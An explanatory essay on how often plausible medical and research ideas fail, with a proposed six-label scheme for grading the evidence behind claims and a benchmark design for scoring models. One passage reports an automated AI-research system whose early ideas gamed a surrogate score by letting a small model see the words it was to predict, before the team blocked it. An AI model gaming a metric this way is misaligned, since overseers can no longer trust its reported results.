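*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) checked 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease against databases of genetic findings and found support for 2,166 of them, or 7.3%. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from phase I to launch, and 3.7 times as likely when the support came from diseases caused by a single gene. In most fields of medicine, the advantage was largest in phases II and III, where trials test whether drugs work. The advantage also grew with the researchers' confidence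 that they had identified the right gene, but the size of the gene's effect on the disease made no clear difference.

Most of these drugs still fail, since if 6% of unsupported drugs win approval, a ratio of 2.6 implies about 16% for supported ones. The ratio also applies only to targets that companies had already taken into human trials. By itself, a link between a gene and a disease is much weaker evidence that targeting the gene will produce a useful drug. For type 2 diabetes, approved drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes behind inherited forms of the disease, but on only 3 more of the 862 genes that large genome scans have linked to it.

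*Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that researchers found most of the genetic support after the drug programmes had started, so it is uncertain how much a company would gain by using such support to choose targets. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

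### From animals to patients

Most therapies that help animals never become approved treatments. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) collected 367 therapies from 122 systematic reviews. Of the 281 therapies first studied in animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached a study in humans, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval.

The other 95% did not all fail a test, since 60% never reached a randomised trial. Of those that did, about one in eight won approval. The review *Animal to human translation* describes an older sample of 101 articles reporting promising therapies based on animal data. Researchers had tested 16 of the therapies in clinical trials, with positive results for 12. The success rate was therefore 75% of the therapies tested but 12% of those proposed.

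Ineichen and colleagues also report an "86% concordance" between positive animal and clinical results. For each of 62 therapies, they compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were, and the pooled ratio was 0.86. This does not mean that a therapy that works in animals has an 86% chance of working in people. Across all therapies, 79% of the animal studies were positive, against 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Some of the clinical studies were small and had no control group, and the team suspects that weak designs inflated the results of these and of the animal studies.

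Even 5% may be too high for animal-tested therapies in general. The sample came from reviews about translation to humans, which researchers may be more likely to write in fields where something has succeeded. The approval rate also varied by disease. It was zero for the 16 therapies for mental health disorders, 1% for the 166 for heart and circulatory conditions (including stroke), and 20% for the 15 for cancer. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of rodent studies of acute injury, found a similarly low rate among drugs that had reached human trials. Of 83 such drugs, 3 were clear successes for the injury in question and 4 were successes with caveats. Another 29 were approved for another condition, so an assistant that checked only whether a drug was "approved" would get a misleading answer.

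### Repurposed drugs for COVID-19

In early 2020, doctors looked for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. They chose candidates mainly because the drugs acted on the virus in the laboratory or had seemed to help against related viruses (Martinez, 2021, *Lack of Effectiveness of Repurposed Drugs for COVID-19 Treatment*). According to *Elements of Viral Outbreak Preparedness*, the American regulator authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on 28 March 2020, based on laboratory studies, and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June. Large randomised trials found that the drug did not reduce deaths among hospital patients and caused side effects, including harm to the heart.

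Most of the other candidates did little better. The 2026 review *Effectiveness of oral and inhaled repurposed and antiviral pharmaceutical treatments* covered 124 randomised trials in patients outside hospital and found no consistent benefit from most repurposed drugs. Inhaled budesonide, metformin and sulodexide had limited effects or helped only in some settings. *Lessons Learnt from COVID-19* describes the few successes as mainly symptom treatments, mostly for severely ill patients in hospital.

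These results are for drugs that doctors picked in a hurry for a new disease, often based on little more than a laboratory result, so they do not show that repurposing usually fails. The review *Drug repurposing* cites estimates that about 30% of repurposing efforts end in approval, compared with about 10% for new drugs, though other researchers find no advantage for repurposing.

The pandemic also produced false positives, results that favour a useless drug by chance. Maziarz and Stencel (2022), in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, counted 2,302 active or planned randomised trials in December 2020, of which 168 tested hydroxychloroquine. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a favourable result in each trial, we should expect about four such results from 168 independent trials, and the chance of at least one is about 99%. Someone who read only the favourable trials could easily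 have concluded that the drug worked.

### What a positive trial adds

The success rates above can serve as a rough prior, the probability that a treatment works before anyone sees the result of a new trial. Suppose the trial has 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if the treatment works. Many trials accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, so the chance of one in the treatment's favour is 2.5%. With a prior of *p*, the probability that the treatment works after a positive result is:

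0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.025(1 − *p*))

Take 1,000 treatments of which 10%, or 100, really work. Trials will give positive results for 80 of those and, by luck, for about 22 or 23 of the 900 useless ones. So about 78% of the treatments with a positive trial work. The same formula gives the other figures here, with each result serving as the prior for the next trial:

| Prior | After one positive trial | After two positive trials |
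|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24% | 91% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% |
| 30% | 93% | 99.8% |

A negative result lowers the probability too, from a prior of 10% to about 2%, or from a prior of 30% to about 8%.

This calculation assumes that chance is the only source of error, so it overstates how informative real trials are. If design flaws raise the chance of a false positive from 2.5% to 10%, one positive trial raises a 10% prior to only 47%. Selective publication also weakens the evidence. Suppose researchers run five trials and a reader learns only that at least one was positive. A useless treatment has a 12% chance of producing at least one positive result, so a reader who started with a 10% prior should end at about 48%. A second positive trial adds less than the table suggests if it shares the first trial's flaws.

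The calculation treats "works" as yes or no, though a real effect may be too small to matter. It also covers only the outcome the trial measured, which may be a surrogate outcome.

### What to say about an untested treatment

An assistant could give the rate for the closest group of treatments and say which group it is. For a therapy that has helped only mice, it might say: "No one has tested this in people. In a survey of therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier, about 1 in 20 had won approval." For a drug about to enter phase II, it could say that about one in seven of these drugs reaches the market. The rate is harder to estimate for an established operation that has never had a trial. The assistant could mention that about a quarter of the trials of established practices in three leading journals went against the practice, but it should add that researchers may have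 picked those practices because they looked doubtful.

The rate should also depend on how good the evidence for the mechanism is. Radiotherapy for large goitres was much more likely to ease patients' breathing than a typical untested drug is to help anyone, because studies had already measured every step but the last. Genetic support is the one feature of a mechanism for which there are good figures, and it matters even after a trial. If we treat approval as a rough measure of whether a drug works, a drug might start with a 6% chance of working without genetic support and a 16% chance with it. After one positive trial of the kind described above, those chances would rise to about 67% and 86%. For other features, such as whether a result comes from cells in a dish or from several species of animal, an assistant would have to use judgement and should say that its figure is a guess.

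## Choosing labels for the support behind a claim

An assistant has to know what kind of evidence this treatment has before it can say how often treatments like it fail. It could record this in a support label, a short note, attached to a claim, on what supports it. The six labels below are a proposal, not an established standard. They are adapted from medicine's systems for grading evidence, and nobody has tested whether different people would apply them in the same way.

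### Six labels

| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measured | Studies compared the outcome itself in the relevant people | Beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack |
| Indirect data | Studies measured only a surrogate outcome, or studied different people | Flecainide prevents deaths after a heart attack (in 1987) |
| Mechanism tested | Experiments support part of the mechanism, but there are no outcome data | Hydroxychloroquine treats COVID-19 (in early 2020) |
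| Reasoning only | There is an argument, but no experiment on this treatment | Babies are safer sleeping on their fronts (when Spock first advised it) |
| Tested, no benefit | Studies measured the outcome and ruled out a worthwhile benefit, or found harm | Hydroxychloroquine prevents deaths in hospital patients with COVID-19 (now) |
| Support unknown | The assistant can't say what studies exist | Any of these, if the assistant has not checked |

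The scheme follows GRADE in judging each outcome separately and in treating evidence as indirect when it comes from surrogate outcomes or from patients unlike those the claim is about. Like the US Preventive Services Task Force, it separates "this does not help" from "we can't tell". The Oxford levels group all mechanism-based reasoning together, but this scheme splits it into two labels because a laboratory result supports a claim more strongly than an argument does.

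The labels are not ranks, since "Tested, no benefit" can rest on evidence as good as any behind "Outcome measured". They also don't replace a probability, because a claim labeled "Reasoning only" may still be very likely true.

A claim is demonstrated if its label is "Outcome measured" and the result supports it. It is mechanism-only if its label is "Mechanism tested" or "Reasoning only". It is also mechanism-only if the indirect data are about a surrogate, because the step from the surrogate to the outcome is then inferred. If the data come from people other than those the claim is about, the claim is demonstrated for the people studied and inferred for anyone else.

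### Assigning a label

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.
2. For each claim, write down the population, the intervention, what it is compared with, and the outcome. If the answer leaves one of these out, use what the person asking would assume.
3. Ask what studies measured, and in whom. If the assistant can't say, the label is "Support unknown".
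4. Otherwise, choose the most direct support available. Look first for studies of the outcome in the relevant people, then for indirect data, then for experiments on the mechanism. If there are none of these, the label is "Reasoning only".
5. Add a few words on the design, size and result of the studies, and the date of the search.

The date matters because the right label can change. Hydroxychloroquine went from "Mechanism tested" to "Tested, no benefit" within a year.

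### An annotated answer

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with arthritis in her knees asks about kelmora extract, a fictional supplement. The assistant replies:

> Kelmora extract blocks an enzyme that breaks down cartilage, so it slows the wear in your knees. It lowers inflammation, eases arthritis pain and makes knee surgery less likely. Taking it with black pepper helps you absorb more of it. It is safe with blood thinners.

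The answer contains seven claims. The studies in this table are as fictional as the supplement.

| Claim | What studies measured | Label |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the enzyme | Enzyme activity in cartilage cells in a dish | Mechanism tested |
| It slows wear in the knees | The same cell experiment, and nothing in people | Mechanism tested |
| It lowers inflammation | A blood marker in 60 people over eight weeks | Indirect data (surrogate) |
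| It eases arthritis pain | Pain in 300 people with arthritic knees, in a randomised trial; the extract beat a placebo by 6 points out of 100 | Outcome measured (small benefit) |
| It makes surgery less likely | Operations over five years in a randomised trial: 400 of 4,000 people on the extract, 404 of 4,000 on a placebo | Tested, no benefit |
| Black pepper improves absorption | Nothing; the idea comes from other plant extracts | Reasoning only |
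| It is safe with blood thinners | The assistant did not look | Support unknown |

Splitting the first sentence matters most because the word "so" links a result experimenters saw in a dish to an effect in the knee that nobody has measured. The claim about blood thinners has the least support and could do the most damage if it is wrong, but it is worded as confidently as the rest.

A better answer could leave out the enzyme and say, "In a trial of 300 people with arthritic knees, kelmora eased pain slightly more than a placebo. In a much larger trial, it did not prevent knee operations. I haven't checked whether it is safe with blood thinners, so I suggest asking a pharmacist before you take it."

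### Hard cases

Observational studies measure the outcome, so they get the label "Outcome measured", but with a note that the treatment wasn't randomly assigned. If good randomised trials and observational studies disagree, as they did on hormone replacement therapy, the label should normally be based on the trials.

No trial includes a patient exactly like the one asking. If the kelmora trial enrolled people aged 50 to 65, one labeller might call its result direct evidence for a 70-year-old and another might call it indirect. A workable rule is to treat the data as direct unless someone can give a reason to expect a different effect, and to include any such reason in the label. Applying this rule still takes judgement, and labellers will probably disagree about it more than about anything else.

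A claim about a mechanism and a claim about its outcome need separate labels, because one can be true when the other is false. Flecainide blocks sodium channels, but it did not save lives as predicted. A false theory can also lead to advice that works, as with the old theory that "bad air" caused epidemics, which McCormick (2026) discusses in *Position*. Foul places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health, so the advice to clean up could have earned the label "Outcome measured" even though the theory behind it was false.

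Observers at the time could not have determined whether smells or microbes caused disease by recording more cases, because both came from the same filth. Settling the question took evidence that separated the two. McCormick argues that many incompatible mechanisms can usually fit the same observations, so a coherent explanation is not evidence that its mechanism is real. The label "Mechanism tested" should therefore require an experiment that could have come out differently if the mechanism were wrong.

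**"No evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect".** In the kelmora surgery trial, about 10% of each group had an operation. The data are compatible with a range from about 1.4 percentage points fewer operations on the extract to 1.2 points more. If the extract would be worth taking only for a reduction of at least 2 points, the trial rules out a worthwhile benefit. Suppose instead that the trial had only 100 people in each group, with 10 operations in both. The range would then be about 8 points fewer to 8 points more, which doesn't exclude a large effect, so the label should be "Outcome measured (result unclear)". The labeller has to choose the smallest worthwhile benefit, preferably before looking at the result.

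Labels should distinguish between searching and finding nothing, and not searching at all. "Reasoning only" means that no relevant studies turned up, which an assistant can't know without looking. If it answers from memory, it can say that it knows of no trial, but the label should stay "Support unknown". After a search, it should say where and when it looked. Even a careful search can miss unpublished studies.

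### The Knowledge Layer Model

Some developers have already proposed labels for AI answers. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, specify a record that a system would keep with each answer, linking its claims to evidence. One version of the specification includes six labels, which a program assigns from numerical scores. It tries the rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

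| Order | Label | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speculative | Evidence below 0.05 |
| 2 | Contested | Coherence below 0.40 and evidence at least 0.20 |
| 3 | Outdated | Freshness below 0.30 |
| 4 | Stable | Grounded confidence at least 0.65, evidence at least 0.60, coherence at least 0.72 and attributed mass at least 0.65 |
| 5 | Probable | Evidence at least 0.35 and declared confidence at least 0.45, or grounded confidence at least 0.55 |
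| 6 | Uncertain | No earlier rule fits |

Declared confidence is the confidence the system states, and grounded confidence is a figure it calculates from the recorded evidence. None of the rules depends on what kind of study the evidence came from. Suppose a system in 1987 had read many recent, consistent articles recommending flecainide, and scored the claim that the drug prevents deaths at 0.8 for evidence, coherence and freshness, and at 0.7 for the rest. The label would be "Stable", although no adequate study had measured deaths.

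The specification handles missing information well. If a system can't produce a score, it must record that the score is missing and why, and it may not enter a zero. But the labels lose some of this information because the program skips any rule that needs a missing score. A claim with no scores at all therefore gets the label "Uncertain", the same as a claim with mediocre scores. A separate label such as "Support unknown" would distinguish the two.

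Ozturk and Aydiner also report a failure in their own system. They built 105 test claims, of which their source supported 29, contradicted 64 and did not address 12. A program then scored each claim by how many words it shared with the source. Contradicted claims averaged 0.89 and supported claims 0.78. A claim that the source did not address outscored a contradicted one in under 1% of pairs. This is probably because changing a number or adding "not" can make a sentence contradict the source while leaving nearly all its words in place.

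They then wrote a separate program to detect contradictions. On 95 new constructed claims, it caught 52 of the 59 contradicted ones and wrongly flagged 3 of the 26 supported ones. It did much worse on 236 answers from a live model, where the main version caught 33 of 59 invented answers but also flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. That version failed the standard they had set in advance. Both authors work for the company that develops the system, so their account of its failures is more believable than a favourable one would be. They have not yet tested whether the labels are consistent.

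Word matching would be an especially poor way to assign support labels. "Flecainide reduced deaths" and "flecainide reduced extra beats" share most of their words, but only the first describes the outcome patients care about.

### Languages that mark how speakers know

Many languages have something like a support label in their grammar, which linguists call an evidential. In Turkish, *Ahmet geldi* means that Ahmet came and the speaker saw it, while *Ahmet gelmiş* means that he came but the speaker did not see it. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* found grammatical evidentials in 237 of 418 languages sampled. Aikhenvald's *Speaking about knowledge* (2023) gives a lower figure of more than a quarter of the world's languages. The figures probably differ partly because of how evidentials are defined, since de Haan counts some modal verbs, such as the Dutch *moeten* ("must").

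Tariana, a language of northern Brazil, has five evidentials, and speakers must use one in every sentence. They mark whether the speaker:

- saw the event
- heard, smelled or felt it
- inferred it from visible traces
- assumed it from reasoning or common sense
- heard about it from someone else

Inferring something, unlike assuming it, requires some physical trace, and the labels "Mechanism tested" and "Reasoning only" differ in a similar way.

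Aikhenvald stresses that evidentials mark the source of information, not its truth or reliability. A speaker can lie by choosing the wrong one, and listeners can challenge the source separately from the content. In an example from Wanka Quechua, a Peruvian language, one speaker uses the marker for reported information to say that the other entered his house. The other demands to know who says so, and the first replies, now using the marker for direct evidence, that many people saw it. Aikhenvald found no similar practice of correcting expressions of certainty, which people treat as a personal matter. A support label could have the same advantage over a bare "probably", since a reader can check whether a trial took place.

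However, markers of source can turn into markers of confidence. The Estonian marker for reported information suggests that the speaker doesn't vouch for it, but the equivalent in Shipibo-Konibo, another Peruvian language, doesn't imply doubt. Wintu, a Californian language, had five evidentials in the 1930s. By the 1950s only two remained, and both had also come to suggest certainty or doubt, perhaps under the influence of English. English-speaking users might likewise read "Reasoning only" as "probably false".

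Evidentials also mark only how the speaker learned something. A Tariana speaker who heard about a drug trial would use the "reported" marker whether the trial was excellent or worthless. Almost everything a language model knows about medicine is reported in this sense, so its labels have to describe what the original researchers measured.

English can mark a claim as secondhand with words such as "reportedly", but readers may pay them little attention. *Does source reliability moderate the survival processing effect?* describes an experiment in which Turkish speakers remembered statements with the firsthand marker better than those with the secondhand one. English speakers showed no such difference when words like "reportedly" marked the source. This gives some reason to put labels in a fixed and visible place, though the experiment tested memory for sentences about things like someone drinking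 tea, and the result may not apply to medical decisions.

The wording can also affect models that read the text. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 fairly small models false statements worded in different ways. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, and reports of someone else's belief were among the least.

### A policy claim

The same procedure works outside medicine. Suppose a city council says free bus passes for teenagers will improve school attendance. The population is teenagers in that city, the intervention is a free pass, the comparison is the current fare, and the outcome is days of school attended.

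If a pilot scheme counted bus journeys, the label is "Indirect data", because teenagers could have used the pass at weekends rather than to get to school. Attendance figures from another city are also indirect if most teenagers there live too far from school to walk. If the council gave passes to pupils at 20 randomly chosen schools and compared their attendance with that of pupils at 20 others, the label is "Outcome measured". The labeller should count schools as well as pupils, since a flu outbreak or a new head teacher can affect everyone at one school. If the council has only the argument that cheaper travel removes a reason to stay at home, the label is "Reasoning only".

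Policy claims often include a value judgement too. Whether the council should pay for the passes depends on what else it could buy with the money, and a support label can't settle that.

### Research ideas before and after testing

In machine-learning research, people judge many ideas before anyone has tried them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how accurate such judgements are. They used ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers had already rated the written proposals. The team randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each implementing them and writing up the results. New reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated the finished papers out of 10.

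| Score | Human ideas (19), before and after | AI ideas (24), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9, then 4.9 | 5.8, then 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4, then 4.5 | 5.7, then 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8, then 4.8 | 6.0, then 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6, then 4.0 | 5.4, then 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They ended up lower, but that difference could be chance because there were so few projects.

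Before the experiments, the label for "this method works better than existing ones" would have been "Reasoning only", and reviewers often made their praise conditional on good results. Afterwards the label was "Outcome measured", at least for the models and tests the researchers used. Ratings of expected effectiveness hardly predicted the ratings given after the experiments (correlations of 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas), though the samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship. If ratings of proposals carry little information, we would expect AI and human ideas to be rated similarly after the experiments, whichever had been rated higher before. The result may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging untested ideas as much as the quality of the AI's ideas.

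Researchers can now automate the testing. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code and shows the model the results. One task was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The system cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1. During its search, the system judged ideas by a surrogate measure, how well the small model predicted text after a fixed 25 minutes of training. In early versions, some ideas improved this score by letting the small model see the words it was supposed to predict. The team blocked this and timed the best solution directly, so the final claim about speed should be labelled "Outcome measured".

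Current models can also forecast results with some success. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models to predict how 288 proposed changes would affect scores on eight machine-learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes it was scored on, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. The direction may have been easier to guess than usual, because the team had asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the score worse. On this evidence, an assistant could reasonably say that an untested idea has an 80% chance of helping, but it should still label the claim "Reasoning only" until someone runs the experiment.

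## Building a test and scoring the labels

To measure how often a model's support labels are right, researchers need claims whose correct labels they already know. No benchmark (a standard test for models) listed on arXiv or PubMed in early December 2026 appears to test directly whether models can separate claims supported only by a plausible mechanism from those demonstrated empirically.

A few existing tests come close to measuring whether a model can separate plausible claims from demonstrated ones. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 are graded on a four-level scale of evidence strength, and 395 are medical reversals. But a low grade could mean either that the outcome data are poor or that there are none. The test in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help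 Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses the verdict "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims that have no real evidence behind them, so the claim that a drug works would get the same verdict whether the drug had failed in trials or had never been tried.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed trials, hiding the results, and asking how likely each trial was to succeed. This would show whether their predictions reflect how often plausible treatments fail, but a model could score well without being able to tell which treatments have outcome data. Somebody still has to build a test of that ability, and the design below is one proposal.

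### Where the right answers come from

Each item needs a claim that names the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. It also needs separate columns for the support label and for whether the claim is true as far as anyone knows. Systematic reviews can supply demonstrated claims, and lists of medical reversals can supply refuted ones. Mechanism-only claims are harder to find because the builder has to show that no study measured the outcome. Cochrane reviews that found no trials on a question are a good place to start, but the builder must also check for observational studies.

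The builder should be able to trace every answer to a source. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes Med Evidence Bench, which links each medical claim in its scoring criteria to a passage in a particular version of a document and stores the certainty of the evidence separately. Anyone who doubts an answer can check the passage, and the builder can find the affected items when a guideline changes.

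Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026), in *From Mutation to Medication*, tested whether models recommend cancer drugs to patients whose tumours have a mutation that makes the drug ineffective. Failure rates ranged from 21.8% to 81.4%, but they depended heavily on which database supplied the correct answers. They published the 949 entries they had flagged and the rule that removed each one, so others can check whether the exclusions were fair.

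In *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) object that developers of medical AI treat expert opinions and guidelines as the truth about treatments, though both often hide uncertainty and differences between patients. This is a reason to read the studies a guideline cites before assigning a support label, because the guideline may firmly recommend a treatment when the studies measured only a surrogate outcome.

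### Choosing the claims

Most demonstrated claims also sound plausible, so a model could do well on a careless test just by judging plausibility. To prevent this, the builder can include equal numbers of claims from each cell of this table:

| | Outcome data show a benefit | Outcome data show no benefit, or don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Sounds plausible** | Beta-blockers prevent deaths after a heart attack | Flecainide prevents deaths after a heart attack |
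| **Sounds implausible** | Beta-blockers prevent deaths in heart failure | Copper bracelets prevent strokes |

Beta-blockers make the heart beat less forcefully, so doctors long avoided giving them to patients whose hearts already pumped too weakly. Trials then showed that the drugs reduce deaths in many of these patients. A model that calls every plausible claim demonstrated and every implausible claim undemonstrated will get two of the four groups right. It would get everything right on a test that included only plausible claims that have been demonstrated and implausible claims that haven't.

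Matched pairs are a stricter test. The builder writes two versions of an item that differ only in the support for the claim. Suppose the claim is that tarvexin, a fictional drug, prevents hip fractures:

- **Version A:** "In a randomised trial, 2,000 people over 70 took tarvexin or a placebo for three years. Hip fractures were a third less common on tarvexin."
- **Version B:** "In a randomised trial, 2,000 people over 70 took tarvexin or a placebo for three years. Hip bone density was 4% higher on tarvexin."

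The correct label is "Outcome measured" for version A and "Indirect data" for version B. A model should get credit only if it labels both versions correctly. A model that labels everything "Outcome measured" gets half the items right but none of the pairs.

Models can help write the pairs. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of a set of medical answers. Two models first had to agree that a type of error could fit the answer, and a third model wrote it in. A program then checked that the edits stayed within set limits, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care. One of their 13 error types is close to an overclaim, in which a study of people with severe, treatment-resistant depression becomes a claim that the drug works for depression. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of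 their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers of each pair agreed only 69.2% of the time, so people should check model-written pairs.

Every answer also needs a date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) dates each of the 317 reversals in its benchmark, 87 of which are in medicine. It tests all models on one fixed version, with new reversals planned only for later releases. Models got almost all of the long-settled items right but did much worse on recent ones. This suggests that a test made up of famous cases like flecainide would mostly measure memory, although the recent questions may just be harder.

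### Checking that people agree on the labels

Two annotators should label every claim without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of claims on which they match, but some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 200 claims. Both call the same 90 demonstrated and the same 80 mechanism-only, so they agree on 170, or 85%. In total, the first calls 100 demonstrated and the second calls 110. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 50% of the claims. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

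Experts can agree closely on a narrow question. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) had three specialists judge whether a model's wording matched the strength of a recommendation and of the evidence for it. Their agreement, measured with a kappa for more than two raters, was 0.912. However, the specialists already knew how the guideline had graded each statement and had only two options. Annotators who start from the studies and choose among six labels will probably agree less.

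Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed doctors' verdicts on answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Doctors disagreed on 28.0% of the cases in which the question was ambiguous or lacked information, and on about 13% of the others, including those where medicine had no clear answer. This difference is a reason to state the patient, comparison and outcome in each claim, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

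If two annotators disagree, a third person has to decide. The builder should keep the disputed claims and report results on them separately, because deleting them would make the test easier than real use.

### Shortcuts and how to block them

A model can often find the right label without understanding the evidence:

| Shortcut | Why it works | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "Trial" and "placebo" appear mostly in demonstrated claims | Use these words in both versions of a pair |
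| Source style | Demonstrated claims come from journals and the rest from supplement sellers | Rewrite every item in the same plain style |
| Memorised answer | The model has read about the treatment | Add fictional treatments and results newer than the model's training data |
| Retrieved answer | The model searches the web and finds the review or the answer key | Block the pages that give the answer away |

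To check the first two controls, the builder can train a simple classifier to guess the label from word counts alone, a baseline that the evidence-grade study also uses. If the classifier does much better than chance, the wording still reveals the label. SciConBench, a benchmark that blocks leaked answers, is a precedent for handling retrieved answers.

An assistant is often supposed to remember what trials found, so the builder can test memory separately by presenting each claim first without any evidence and then with it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with biological hypotheses, adding up to 16 experimental results one at a time. For a claim about a fictional drug, the right label before any evidence is "Support unknown". If a model correctly labels a claim about a real drug at that stage, it is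 relying on memory or guessing, and the score belongs in a separate column.

A test with only memory questions can also make models look better than they are. On Med Evidence Bench, ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on questions about guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory cases.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a model sorts 100 demonstrated and 100 mechanism-only claims. A confusion table compares its labels with the right ones:

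| Right label | Model says "demonstrated" | Model says "mechanism-only" |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 95 | 5 |
| Mechanism-only | 40 | 60 |

The model's accuracy is (95 + 60) / 200, or 77.5%. Its overclaim rate, the share of mechanism-only claims that it labels as demonstrated, is 40 / 100, or 40%. With only 100 such claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 50%. Of the 135 claims that the model labels as demonstrated, 95 are, so that label is correct about 70% of the time.

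That last figure depends on the mix of claims. The test has equal numbers of both, but perhaps only a fifth of the claims that an assistant makes in real use are demonstrated. Out of 1,000 claims, 200 would then be demonstrated, and the model would label 190 of them correctly. It would also call 40% of the other 800 demonstrated, which is 320 claims. So its "demonstrated" label would be right for 190 out of 510 claims, or 37%. The general formula, where *b* is the share of claims that are demonstrated, *h* is the share of those that the model recognises and *o* is its overclaim rate, is:

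*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*o*)

The model hasn't changed, but most of its "demonstrated" labels are now wrong. To make this label right 90% of the time at the same *b* and *h*, developers would need to cut the overclaim rate to about 2.6%. A test report should therefore give the formula's result for several values of *b*, especially if nobody has measured the mix in real use.

A model can get a low overclaim rate by labeling every claim mechanism-only, so the report should also give the share of demonstrated claims that the model labels mechanism-only, which is 5% here. When all six labels are used, the report should also state how often the model answers "Support unknown", since a model that always gave that answer would never overclaim.

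The closest published measure to an overclaim rate comes from Maida and colleagues, who asked GPT-5.2 about 59 guideline statements on bowel cancer and polyps. The wording of its answers was appropriate for 37 of the 41 statements with high- or moderate-quality evidence (90.2%), but for only 8 of the 18 with low-quality evidence (44.4%). Most of the inappropriate wording was too assertive. But low-quality evidence can still include outcome data, so these figures aren't an overclaim rate for mechanism-only claims. The sample of 18 statements is also small.

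### Scoring order

If the right answers have an order, such as the four levels of GRADE certainty, researchers can use Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the claims by the right answers and by the model's answers, and take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each claim. For *n* claims without ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If the right order of five claims is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the model's is 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Four certainty levels produce many ties, which need a slightly different calculation. Rank correlation doesn't detect inflated labels, so a model that labels very low certainty "low", low "moderate" and moderate "high" still scores 1.

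AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model's scores separate two groups of claims. The model gives each claim a score, such as its probability that the claim is demonstrated. Researchers then compare every demonstrated claim with every mechanism-only claim, and count 1 if the demonstrated claim scored higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average of these values. If two demonstrated claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two mechanism-only claims score 0.6 and 0.2, the four comparisons give 1, 1, ½ and 1, so the AUROC is 0.875. A model that can't tell the groups apart will score about 0.5. For matched pairs, Farrow and colleagues use the same counting rule but compare each item only with its partner.

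AUROC can also measure how well a model's hedging predicts its errors. *MRI-Eval* (2026) examined 5,460 free-text answers that four models gave about MRI scanners. Hedging words predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance, so they didn't help readers judge which answers to trust.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common demonstrated claims are, but the reliability of the "demonstrated" label does. This makes AUROC useful for comparing models on different test sets, but a user can't judge from it how far to trust a label.

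### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures how close a model's probabilities are to the truth. If the model gives probability *p* to a statement, its penalty is (*p* − 1)² if the statement is true and *p*² if it is false, and the Brier score is the average penalty. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The statement can be the claim itself ("flecainide prevents deaths") or a statement about its support ("studies have measured deaths on flecainide"). A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, so researchers should score the two kinds separately.

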